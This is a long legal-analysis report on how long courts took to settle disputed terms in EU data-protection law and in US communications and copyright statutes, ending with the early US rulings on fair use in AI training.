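From 2014 to 2017 the total was between four and six a year, so the GDPR made little visible difference in its first three years. The drop in 2021 is probably exaggerated, because Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou relied on the Court's subject labels. These had already missed two important cases from 2020, which they added by hand, and DPcuria lists four rulings between June and November 2021 alone. But DPcuria also includes some judgments on related laws, such as the rules on police data. Both counts show a steep rise after 2021, and Böszörmenyi gives a similar figure of more than 50 rulings in 2023 and 2024 together.

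Even the early totals overstate how much the Court clarified the GDPR. Several of the judgments from 2019 and 2020 dealt with the 1995 directive, because judges generally apply the law in force when the events took place. Disputes under the GDPR were still moving through regulators and national courts. Böszörmenyi counts nearly 80 data-protection references since 2021.

DPcuria lists nine rulings for 2025 but stops at 4 September. Its home page still gave the same total in April 2026, along with 38 pending references, so a lower figure for 2025 isn't evidence of a slowdown. The list also leaves out cases that reach the Court by other routes. In April 2026, for example, the Court found that Hungary had breached the GDPR's rules on criminal records, in a case brought by the Commission (LexisNexis, *EU GDPR case law tracker*).

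Getting into court was less of an obstacle than it often is in the United States. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou point out that people can bring data-protection claims in the EU without showing particular harm, and in April 2022 the Court allowed a German consumer association to sue Meta without a mandate from any user. Compensation claims do require damage, under Article 82. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou classify 25 of the 78 judgments they studied as litigation meant to bring about change beyond the individual case, and all 25 came through preliminary references.

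### The one-stop-shop

Large technology firms faced an additional source of delay. If a firm handles data across borders, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead under the one-stop-shop system. For many of the biggest US firms, this is the Irish Data Protection Commission. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who can object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators and the European Data Protection Supervisor, makes a binding decision. The firm can't challenge the outcome in a national court until the lead regulator issues its final decision.

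The other regulators have limited ways around this. In June 2021, in a Facebook case referred by a Brussels appeals court, the Court of Justice held that a regulator other than the lead one can take a cross-border case to court only in situations the GDPR allows.

None of the four disputes that began under the GDPR came through the one-stop-shop, its procedure for cross-border cases. The Austrian claimant sued in a civil court, the fine against Deutsche Wohnen and the complaint about SCHUFA were domestic German matters, and the dispute over Meta's legal ground for advertising reached the Court of Justice through a competition authority's case. Cases outside that procedure could reach the Court sooner.

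After the GDPR took effect, users and non-users complained to the Irish regulator about how WhatsApp handled personal data. In December 2018 the regulator began investigating whether WhatsApp gave people enough information. Other regulators objected to its draft decision, and the board told the Irish regulator to find further breaches and raise the fine, which came to €225 million. WhatsApp challenged the Irish decision in an Irish court and the board's decision in the General Court. The later dates below come from the Court of Justice of the EU's digest of judgments for February 2026.

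| Stage of the WhatsApp case | Period | Months (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Irish investigation and draft decision | Dec 2018 – Dec 2020 | 24 |
| Objections and talks with other regulators | Dec 2020 – June 2021 | 5 |
| Binding decision by the board | June – 28 July 2021 | 2 |
| Final Irish decision | 28 July – 20 Aug 2021 | 1 |
| General Court, including the time to file | 20 Aug 2021 – 7 Dec 2022 | 16 |
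| Appeal to the Court of Justice | 7 Dec 2022 – 10 Feb 2026 | 38 |

The regulators took 32 months, and the EU courts then took another 54 to decide whether WhatsApp could challenge the board's decision. The General Court ruled that it could not, because the board's decision was an intermediate step and only the Irish decision affected WhatsApp directly. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice disagreed. It ruled that WhatsApp could sue because the board's decision bound the Irish regulator and left it no choice on the points the decision covered.

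The case then went back to the General Court, which has to consider the substance of WhatsApp's objections for the first time. One objection concerns whether the definition of personal data covers the shortened codes WhatsApp made from non-users' phone numbers, as the board decided. More than seven years after the investigation began, no EU court had ruled on that question.

Future cases should be faster, because firms now know that they can go straight to the General Court. They have two months to do so from the day the board publishes its decision on its website. The drawback is that a firm will often have one case there and another in a national court at the same time. If the national case depends on whether the board's decision is valid, the Court of Justice expects the national court to wait for the EU courts to rule, unless it prefers to refer that question itself.

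### What is still open in late 2026

The most prominent open dispute is over "consent or pay", where a service offers people a choice between accepting tracking for advertising and paying a subscription. Firms can cite the Court's remark about "an appropriate fee" in the Meta case. Privacy campaigners argue that consent is not freely given when people must pay to refuse, and in 2024 the European Data Protection Board largely agreed with them about large platforms. The dispute was still unsettled in early December 2026, eight and a half years after the GDPR began to apply and more than ten and a half years after its enactment.

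A consumer law case may provide a hint. In 2015 Facebook told people on its registration page that the service "is and remains free", and a German consumer association objected that users paid with their data. Advocate General Laila Medina agreed with the association in a non-binding opinion on 19 November 2026. She reasoned that personal data and consent to their commercial use have economic value for the network and can therefore be a form of payment, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026). If the judges follow her opinion, they will settle when a firm may call its service free, but whether people who trade their data for access have given valid consent under the GDPR is a separate question.

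LexisNexis' *CJEU and General Court data protection case tracker* lists a pending reference from May 2025, *Groupe Canal+*, on the GDPR's conditions for consent. Data transfers also remain in dispute, although *Schrems II* settled the standard. The Commission has since approved a new arrangement with the United States, which the General Court upheld in *Latombe* in September 2025. When McCann FitzGerald reviewed the year's cases in January 2026, that judgment was under appeal, as was *Bindl*, in which the General Court had ordered the Commission to pay an individual €400 for an unlawful transfer.

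### Could legislators get there first?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. One change would have rewritten the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal for one organisation just because another could identify the people in it. The Court had ruled on pseudonymised data only weeks earlier.

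Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states' governments settled their negotiating position through the Council in October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added wording on pseudonymisation.

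Negotiations on the final text can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. By October its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking*. On 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the changes to the GDPR as planned. The omnibus has therefore not altered any definition, before or after the Court settled it, and all seven rulings stand. If legislators change the definition, firms will be able to dispute the new wording.

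Legislators could still act before the Court in another dispute, over AI training. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of personal data, usually without asking anyone, and rely on legitimate interests as their legal ground. The Council's text contains a new article that White describes as clarifying this ground while requiring appropriate safeguards. But noyb, the campaign group founded by Schrems, argues in its statement *AI* that the article would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful and that the safeguards only repeat duties firms already have. If the article becomes law before the Court of Justice rules on the current wording, the dispute will be coded "amended", and firms will have to find out what the new article means.

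## The US communications statutes

The slowest GDPR dispute that the Court of Justice has settled took a little over nine years from enactment. Disputes over American communications law vary far more in length. The Supreme Court resolved one in less than 17 months, while two others that began with the same act are still open after more than 30 years.

President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 on 8 February 1996. Congress passed it mainly to open local telephone service to competition, but also to ban indecent material online and to shield websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, carries out much of it.

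### Broadband, classified four times

Under the 1996 act, a company offers a "telecommunications service" if it sells transmission to the public and carries whatever customers send without altering it. The FCC can regulate it as a common carrier, like a telephone company. A company offers an "information service" if it gives customers the means to store, process or retrieve information over a network, and it is exempt from most of those rules. In a 2005 opinion on the subject, the Supreme Court traced the second category to older FCC rules for services such as voice and data storage.

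Internet access fits both descriptions because the provider carries data to and from the customer's home but also runs its own services, such as the directory that turns a web address into a computer's numerical address. The choice matters because the FCC needs its common-carrier powers to impose full net neutrality rules, which stop providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for priority.

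In 2000, before the FCC had ruled on the question, the Ninth Circuit decided that cable broadband included a telecommunications service. The FCC disagreed in 2002 and classified it as an information service only. Brand X, a small Californian internet provider that wanted to use the cable companies' lines, challenged the FCC, and the Ninth Circuit stood by its earlier reading. The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit on 27 June 2005.

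The justices disagreed over the meaning of "offer". The FCC argued that cable companies use transmission to deliver a finished product and do not offer it separately. The majority found this reasonable and compared the companies to car dealers, who offer cars and not the engines inside them. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that delivers could hardly deny that it offers delivery. The majority thought the word was ambiguous, so it deferred to the agency under *Chevron*. It also held that the Ninth Circuit's reading did not bind the FCC, because that court had never found the statute unambiguous.

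The decision left the FCC free to change its reading, and it did so as control of the White House changed. A Democratic majority reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, a Republican majority reversed that in 2017, and a Democratic majority restored the 2015 classification in 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld the 2015 classification in 2016 and the 2017 reversal in 2019, because *Chevron* required it only to check that each reading of the statute was reasonable.

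The 2024 order faced stricter review because *Loper Bright* ended deference a month after the industry filed its petition, which Justia's *Ohio Telecom Association, et al v. FCC, et al* (2024) dates to 28 May. Challengers had filed in several circuits, and a lottery sent the cases to the Sixth, which suspended the order in August. On 2 January 2025 the court set the order aside, holding that broadband providers "offer only an 'information service'", as quoted in Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025). The case took seven months, about half the median for appeals from federal agencies.

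The FCC had argued that websites do the storing and processing, and the provider only moves the results. The judges thought that customers still buy a capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere, which was enough to meet the definition. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* notes that the judges could decide the case on the words alone, so they did not have to consider whether Congress must speak more clearly before an agency can decide such an important question.

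The lawyers Brown, Augustino and Mercer (2025), in *Applying Loper Bright, Sixth Circuit Sets Aside FCC's Net Neutrality Rules*, describe the ruling as the end of the agency's "vacillations", and it probably is for some years. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts. But a future FCC could issue a new order and hope that the lottery assigns the case to another circuit, which would be free to disagree with the Sixth.

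Consumer groups that had defended the order decided in August 2025 not to ask the Supreme Court for review, so the dispute still counts as open. The 2005 judgment did not settle it, because the justices held only that the FCC's reading was reasonable. The Sixth Circuit's ruling, which conflicts with the Ninth Circuit's reading from 2000, did not settle it either.

### Section 230 and the consensus that replaced a ruling

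In 1995 a New York trial court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for defamatory statements on one of its bulletin boards, partly because it moderated them. Chris Cox, then a Republican congressman, read about the case and later called the decision "surpassingly stupid", according to Reason's *Section 230 Heads to the Supreme Court* (2022). Congress responded with Section 230, which forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

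American libel law also recognises distributors, such as bookshops, which become liable only once they know about the libellous material. Section 230 does not mention distributors, so on one reading an online service that received a complaint and did nothing could still be liable as one.

Kenneth Zeran's case tested whether Section 230 protects an online service that knows about a harmful post. In April 1995 an anonymous America Online user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats. He complained repeatedly, then sued the company for being slow to remove the posts. On 12 November 1997 the Fourth Circuit held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected the company even after it knew about the posts. The judges feared that online services would otherwise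 delete anything that drew a complaint.

The *Zeran* ruling came 21 months after enactment and bound only the federal courts of five states. The Supreme Court declined to review it, but other appeals courts adopted much the same reading. For firms this was nearly as good as a Supreme Court judgment, because they could host reviews, comments and videos from millions of people and get most lawsuits over them dismissed early. The question of liability after a complaint counts as partly settled after more than 30 years, although firms had a usable answer in less than two.

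The consensus lasted while plaintiffs sued over what users had posted. Later suits challenged how platforms choose and present posts. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of attacks by Hamas argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped the group find supporters. The Second Circuit held that arranging and distributing other people's content is part of publishing it, so Section 230 applied.

On 3 October 2022, the Supreme Court agreed to consider the question in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The justices agreed to decide whether the immunity covers "targeted recommendations" or only traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to display something (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2022). RCFP, a group that provides legal help to journalists, found the decision to take the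 case surprising because the justices usually wait for lower courts to disagree.

On 18 May 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide how Section 230 applied to the claim against Google. It had decided in a companion case against Twitter that hosting terrorist content on an ordinary platform did not amount to aiding terrorism, so the claim would fail whatever Section 230 meant. Although the parties had briefed and argued the question in full, the decision did not clarify the statute for firms.

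The first big departure over recommendations came on 27 August 2024, when the Third Circuit decided *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's feed had shown a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, a video of a "blackout challenge" in which people choke themselves, and she died attempting it. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had, a month earlier, treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression under the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection is TikTok's own speech, it isn't information provided by somebody else, so Section 230 does not cover it.

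In *Moody*, the justices ruled on the Constitution and did not interpret Section 230. Defenders of the older view see no contradiction, since a newspaper editor who chooses which letters to print is both expressing a judgment and publishing other people's words. Some Ninth Circuit judges nonetheless found the Third Circuit's argument persuasive in April 2026, according to AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*.

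Other courts have narrowed the immunity by asking what caused the harm. The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, held in 2022 that Section 230 protects a service only if the plaintiff seeks to hold it liable for the improper content of what it published. In 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts adopted that test in the state's lawsuit against Meta over features that allegedly make social media addictive. Under that test, a claim that endless scrolling harms teenagers can go ahead, because the feature would cause the harm whatever the posts contained.

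Nevada's highest court reached a similar result in April 2026. Meta asked the US Supreme Court to reverse it. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) counts an 8–4 split over whether Section 230 protects decisions about how to present posts:

| Reading | Federal appeals courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: decisions about presentation are part of publishing | First, Second, Fifth, Ninth and D.C. Circuits | Texas, Wisconsin, New York (intermediate court) |
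| Narrow: some or all such decisions fall outside the immunity | Third and Fourth Circuits | Massachusetts, Nevada |

Like any company seeking review, Meta has a reason to make the split look as wide and clear as possible. The Fourth Circuit is harder to place than Meta suggests in its petition, which omits a 2025 decision. In that decision, the court used Section 230 to dismiss a suit over the algorithms that had shown extremist posts to the man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston. The Ninth Circuit has also allowed some suits over product design.

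X, formerly Twitter, had described the law quite differently a few months earlier. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed in April, X Corp. urged the justices to leave in place a ruling that rested on the "longstanding consensus interpretation". X had won in the lower court and Meta had lost, which explains much of the difference. The justices declined to hear the case against X on 18 May 2026 (Mealey's, *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA*, 2026). The previous November, they had also declined to hear a case about false product listings on Amazon (Robertson, *US Supreme Court leaves intact Section 230 immunity for false e-commerce listings*, 2025).

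On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal by Meta in the federal litigation over social media addiction. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court considered Section 230 a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. A firm with immunity from suit can usually appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss the case, but a firm with a defence normally has to wait for a final judgment. Appeals courts will therefore have fewer early chances to interpret Section 230, which may further delay settling its meaning.

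About 2,400 lawsuits continued without a ruling on the statute's scope, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Section 230*, Masnick and Beadon (2026) consider early dismissal the law's main benefit, because a full trial may be very expensive for a firm even if it wins.

On 26 August, before the Supreme Court had ruled on Section 230, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve claims by 47 states, as CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) reports. Four states were about to go to trial seeking $1.4 trillion. Five days earlier, MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) had reported a second petition to the Court, this one from the Massachusetts case. A settlement that large can remove the cases in which the justices might have ruled.

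The dispute over recommendations and design is therefore still unresolved. Beim and Rader found that the Supreme Court is most likely to step in when several courts are considering an issue at once and disagreement is spreading, and both are true here. Even so, a ruling is unlikely before mid-2027.

### The autodialer

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with an autodialer. Congress defined this as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. Anyone who receives an illegal call or text can sue without proving financial loss and recover $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. A company that texts a million people by mistake could owe $500 million.

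It was unclear whether the phrase about the number generator applied to "store" as well as "produce". If it applied only to "produce", any system that dialled from a stored list, arguably including every smartphone, was an autodialer.

From 2003 the FCC treated many systems that dial from lists as autodialers, and most courts considered its orders binding. In March 2018 the D.C. Circuit set aside the FCC's latest interpretation as unreasonably broad, and appeals courts began to interpret the definition themselves. The Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits applied the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" to both "store" and "produce", while the Second, Sixth and Ninth read the definition more broadly, which favoured the people receiving the calls.

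Noah Duguid's case ended the split. Facebook kept texting him about attempts to log in to an account, though he had never had one, and he couldn't stop the messages, according to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). The Ninth Circuit let his class action go ahead, but the Supreme Court ruled for Facebook on 1 April 2021. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the capacity to use a number generator is a "necessary feature" of an autodialer, SCOTUSblog reports. The restriction did not apply because Facebook had texted a number already in its records.

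The Court settled the dispute 29 years and three months after the law was enacted and 28 years and three months after its restrictions took effect, but only about two and a half years after the appeals courts began to disagree. This split is among the third that the justices resolve within three years.

The money at stake helps explain the speed. Federal lawsuits under the act grew from a few dozen a year in the late 2000s to more than 4,000 in 2016. Levenson (2021) predicted in *Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban* that the decision would significantly reduce class actions. Filings fell steeply afterwards but later climbed again as plaintiffs turned to other parts of the act, such as the do-not-call rules. These totals include every kind of claim under the act, so they can't show exactly how much of the fall came from the autodialer ruling.

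Some plaintiffs tried to reopen the question through a footnote in the judgment. They argued that a system is still an autodialer if it uses a number generator only to decide the order in which it dials a list. The Eighth and Ninth Circuits rejected this argument in 2022.

### Two fast answers

The dispute over local telephone competition reached the Supreme Court much sooner. Congress required the old local monopolies to lease parts of their networks to new rivals and gave the FCC six months to write the rules. The FCC finished on 8 August 1996. The act had left state regulators to set the prices, but the FCC told them what method to use. State regulators and the incumbent companies argued that the FCC had no power to do this.

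Challengers could go directly to an appeals court, and a lottery brought their cases together in the Eighth Circuit, which sided with the states in July 1997. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment on 25 January 1999, in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board*. It took two years and 11 months to settle who controlled the pricing method, without a circuit split.

Other terms in the same part of the act took much longer to settle. The FCC had to consider whether a rival would be "impaired" without access to a particular piece of the network. In 1999 the Supreme Court decided that the FCC had interpreted this too generously and sent its rule back. Scalia, who wrote the opinion, called the act "a model of ambiguity or indeed even self-contradiction". The D.C. Circuit rejected two more attempts, in 2002 and 2004, before accepting the fourth version in 2006, ten years after enactment.

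The indecency provisions lasted 16 months. They made it a crime to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18 over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where children could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued on the day Clinton signed the act.

Congress had expected this and included a clause for expedited review. A panel of three judges, at least one of them from an appeals court, would hear any facial challenge. The losing side could then appeal directly to the Supreme Court, which could not refuse the case as it usually can. The panel blocked the provisions in June 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down most of them in *Reno v. ACLU* on 26 June 1997.

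No court settled what "indecent" meant in the act. Congress did not define the word, and the justices treated the uncertainty as one reason the law would deter adults from lawful speech. The dispute therefore counts as overtaken.

Congress has used similar clauses in other technology laws. It provided the same three-judge procedure for the Children's Internet Protection Act, which required libraries that received certain federal funds to filter the internet. The Supreme Court upheld that law in June 2003, two and a half years after enactment. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market sent all challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit and set a deadline for filing them. The Supreme Court upheld it less than nine months after enactment.

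The challengers in each of these cases wanted the law struck down. Expedited review of that kind does little for a firm that accepts the law and wants to know how to comply. The telephone rules came closer to helping such firms, because the FCC had to adopt an interpretation by a fixed date and anyone affected could then challenge it directly.

### Why the slow disputes could wait

| Disputed provision | Code | Counted to | Enactment clock | Application clock |
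|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of broadband | Still open | Dec 2026 | Over 30 years 9 months | Same |
| Section 230: liability after a complaint | Partly settled | Dec 2026 | Over 30 years 9 months | Same |
| Section 230: recommendations and design | Still open | Dec 2026 | Over 30 years 9 months | Same |
| Autodialer | Settled | 1 Apr 2021 | 29 years 3 months | 28 years 3 months |
| FCC power over local telephone pricing | Settled | 25 Jan 1999 | 2 years 11 months | Same |
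| Online indecency | Overtaken | 26 June 1997 | 1 year 4 months | Same |

The long times in the table overstate how long firms were in doubt. For much of the period, each of the slow disputes had a temporary answer, from the FCC for broadband and autodialers and from the Fourth Circuit for Section 230. While those answers held, firms had less reason to seek Supreme Court review, and the Court had less reason to grant it.

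Who interpreted a term affected how long the interpretation lasted. The FCC's reading of broadband could change with an election. The *Zeran* consensus was more stable because appeals judges could depart from it only by disagreeing with a growing line of decisions, and for 25 years hardly any did. It eventually weakened because of a kind of claim that the judges in 1997 had not needed to consider.

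Since *Loper Bright*, firms covered by a new federal technology law have to rely more on the appeals courts for a temporary answer about what its disputed terms mean. If the first appeals courts to rule agree, firms may have a workable answer in two or three years, as they did after *Zeran*, but if the courts disagree, firms that operate nationwide may wait far longer.

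## The US copyright statutes, and copyright questions raised by AI

While Congress tied the autodialer rule to one kind of machine, it wrote the Copyright Act of 1976 to cover copies made by any method "now known or later developed". That wording does not go out of date, but courts have to work out what it means whenever a new technology copies or transmits works in a way Congress did not foresee.

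President Gerald Ford signed the Copyright Act of 1976 on 19 October 1976, and most of it took effect on 1 January 1978. It gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their works and perform them in public, among other things. The main exception is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. Congress did not say how much each factor counts.

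Nobody could have sued over streaming in 1976, so the enactment clock is of little use to a streaming company that wants to know how fast courts work. A third clock, the technology clock, is more useful here. It starts when the American public can first buy or use the product that raises the question, and stops at the same authoritative interpretation as the other two.

### Video recorders, streaming and software

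Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in the United States in November 1975. A year later Universal and Disney sued, arguing that viewers who taped films off the air infringed copyright and that Sony was also liable because it sold them the machine. The trial court ruled for Sony in 1979, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for the studios in 1981. The Supreme Court heard argument twice before ruling for Sony, five votes to four, on 17 January 1984, when millions of households already owned a recorder. The majority held that taping a broadcast to watch it later is fair use, and that a company may sell a copying device that is capable of substantial lawful uses.

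The dispute over Aereo concerned a different right, public performance, which the act reserves to copyright owners and which includes transmitting a work "to the public". From March 2012 the company streamed broadcast television to subscribers in New York, giving each a separate tiny antenna in Aereo's building. Aereo argued that each stream was private because it went from one subscriber's antenna only to that subscriber. The broadcasters replied that thousands of strangers watching the same programme are the public, however a company arranges its equipment.

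On 25 June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the broadcasters, mainly because Aereo closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had deliberately brought under the Copyright Act in 1976. The majority left the question of what the ruling meant for cloud storage to a later case.

The Aereo case moved quickly because the broadcasters sued before the service launched and asked for a preliminary injunction. A party that loses such a request can appeal without waiting for a trial. Aereo had won in the lower courts but did not oppose Supreme Court review.

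*Google v. Oracle* took much longer. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform so that programmers who knew Java could easily write apps for Android phones. The lines formed an interface, the set of commands that programs use to call ready-made functions. Oracle, which had bought Java's creator, sued in August 2010.

In Oracle's suit against Google over the Java programming interface, Judge William Alsup, who later decided one of the first cases on AI training, ruled in 2012 that copyright did not protect the interface because it was a "method of operation". The Federal Circuit, which heard the appeal because the suit had included patent claims, reversed in 2014. A jury then found fair use, and the Federal Circuit reversed that finding too. On 5 April 2021 the Supreme Court held 6–2 that Google's copying was fair use.

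The justices assumed, "purely for argument's sake", that copyright protects interfaces, and left the question undecided, saying that technology was changing too fast for them to answer more than the case required. In 1995 the First Circuit had held that the menu commands of a spreadsheet program were an unprotected method of operation. The Supreme Court reviewed that decision and divided four to four, a split that set no precedent. The conflict between the First Circuit and the Federal Circuit remains.

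| Question | Product and arrival | Code | Counted to | Enactment clock | Application clock | Technology clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is home taping for later viewing fair use? | Betamax, Nov 1975 | Settled | 17 Jan 1984 | 7 years 2 months | 6 years 0 months | 8 years 2 months |
| Is streaming from individual antennas a public performance? | Aereo, Mar 2012 | Settled | 25 June 2014 | 37 years 8 months | 36 years 5 months | 2 years 3 months |
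| Is reusing a software interface fair use? | Android phones, Oct 2008 | Settled | 5 Apr 2021 | 44 years 5 months | 43 years 3 months | 12 years 5 months |
| Does copyright protect software interfaces? | Android phones, Oct 2008 | Still open | Dec 2026 | 50 years 1 month | 48 years 11 months | 18 years 1 month |

Measured from the statute's enactment, *Aereo* took about five times as long as the Betamax case, although the Court decided it within 27 months of the product's launch. But measuring from a technology's launch depends on which product is chosen as the starting point. A Canadian website, iCraveTV, streamed American television from late 1999 until a court in Pittsburgh stopped it, and counting from then would add more than 12 years to the 27 months.

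Court rulings also settle less about fair use than about most legal terms. Judges decide fair use on the facts of each case, so the makers of a new product can cite an earlier ruling on another product but cannot be sure of the same result.

### The safe harbour for hosts

By the late 1990s, companies that stored other people's web pages feared they would have to pay for whatever their users copied. Congress responded with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which President Clinton signed on 28 October 1998. Its safe harbour, which took effect the same day, protects a host from damages over material that users upload, if the host meets several conditions.

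The host must not know that the material infringes copyright, or be "aware of facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent", which lawyers call red-flag knowledge. It must remove infringing material promptly once it learns of it or receives a valid notice from the copyright owner. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also adopt and reasonably implement a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". It does not have to monitor its service. Three of these terms led to long disputes.

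Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007 over tens of thousands of clips from its programmes. YouTube's staff had estimated that most of what people watched on the site was copyrighted material, and Viacom argued that this general awareness counted as red-flag knowledge. YouTube argued that a host has to know about particular clips. The Second Circuit agreed with YouTube on 5 April 2012, reasoning that a host can promptly remove only what it can identify. A host has red-flag knowledge if a reasonable person would find a specific infringement obvious from the facts the host already knows. The court sent the case back because some internal emails discussed particular clips, and the parties settled in 2014. The Ninth Circuit also requires specific knowledge, so the legal question is partly settled.

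In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal had it taken down. A copyright owner who sends a takedown notice must state a "good faith belief" that the law does not authorise the use. Lenz argued that nobody can honestly state this without first considering fair use. Universal replied that fair use is only a defence that a user can raise later in court.

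The Ninth Circuit ruled for Lenz on that point in September 2015. But it also held that an owner who sincerely believes the use is unfair has met the requirement, even if the belief is unreasonable. The duty is very hard to enforce because it is so easy to satisfy. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017. The dispute is still open because only one appeals court has ruled on the question.

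The internet provider Cox argued that a "repeat infringer" is someone whom a court has repeatedly found liable. The music company BMG said the term covers anyone who infringes repeatedly, whether or not anyone sues them. On 1 February 2018 the Fourth Circuit agreed with BMG. Few copyright owners sue individual subscribers, so on Cox's reading almost no one would lose an account. The Second Circuit had also read the phrase broadly in 2016. This dispute counts as partly settled.

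Firms waited more than 13 years after enactment for the red-flag ruling, almost 17 for the ruling on notices and more than 19 for the ruling on repeat infringers. All three cases settled after the appeals courts ruled, and the Supreme Court has never interpreted any of the three terms.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Cox v. Sony

The Court came close in 2026. Sony and other music companies had also sued Cox for continuing to serve subscribers after receiving notices that those subscribers were sharing music illegally. The BMG ruling prevented Cox from relying on the safe harbour at trial (Morgan Lewis, *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit ordered the damages recalculated but upheld the finding of contributory liability (responsibility for helping someone else infringe).

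On 25 March 2026 all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Cox, reversing the lower court's decision. The question in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* was whether a provider is liable merely because it keeps serving subscribers who have been the subject of infringement notices (Schmitz, 2026). Justice Clarence Thomas answered that a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that Cox had done neither.

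The ruling did not settle what "repeat infringer" means. It also does not count as an interpretation of a disputed provision, because judges developed the doctrine of contributory liability and neither statute defines it. It is one of a series of cases on the liability of companies whose products help people copy. The Court considered video recorders in the Betamax case in 1984, file-sharing software in 2005 and internet access in 2026. Napster had made sharing music online popular in 1999, nearly 27 years before the last of these rulings.

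The decision may also keep the safe harbour's terms unsettled. Thomas wrote that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability", as quoted by TechSpot. A provider that isn't liable doesn't need a defence, so it has little reason to argue over whether its policy on repeat infringers was good enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, thought the ruling made the safe harbour obsolete, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

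That probably goes too far for hosts. A host stores the material and can remove it, and owners can still sue companies that infringe directly or that profit from infringement they could control. The three terms will matter in those cases, but there may be fewer such cases.

### Training AI models in the United States

Developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles and images to train AI models. In the United States this infringes copyright unless it is fair use, and the courts have concentrated on two of the four fair use factors. Under the first factor, they ask whether training is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose and does not merely replace the original. Under the fourth, they ask what kind of harm to authors counts.

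Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly transformative. He said the plaintiffs therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

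Chhabria thought that a model can harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never reproduces theirs, and he expected that argument to succeed in many future cases. Alsup rejected the argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will create more competing writers. Both judges refused to count the fees that authors could have charged for training licences, because developers owe those fees only if training is not fair use.

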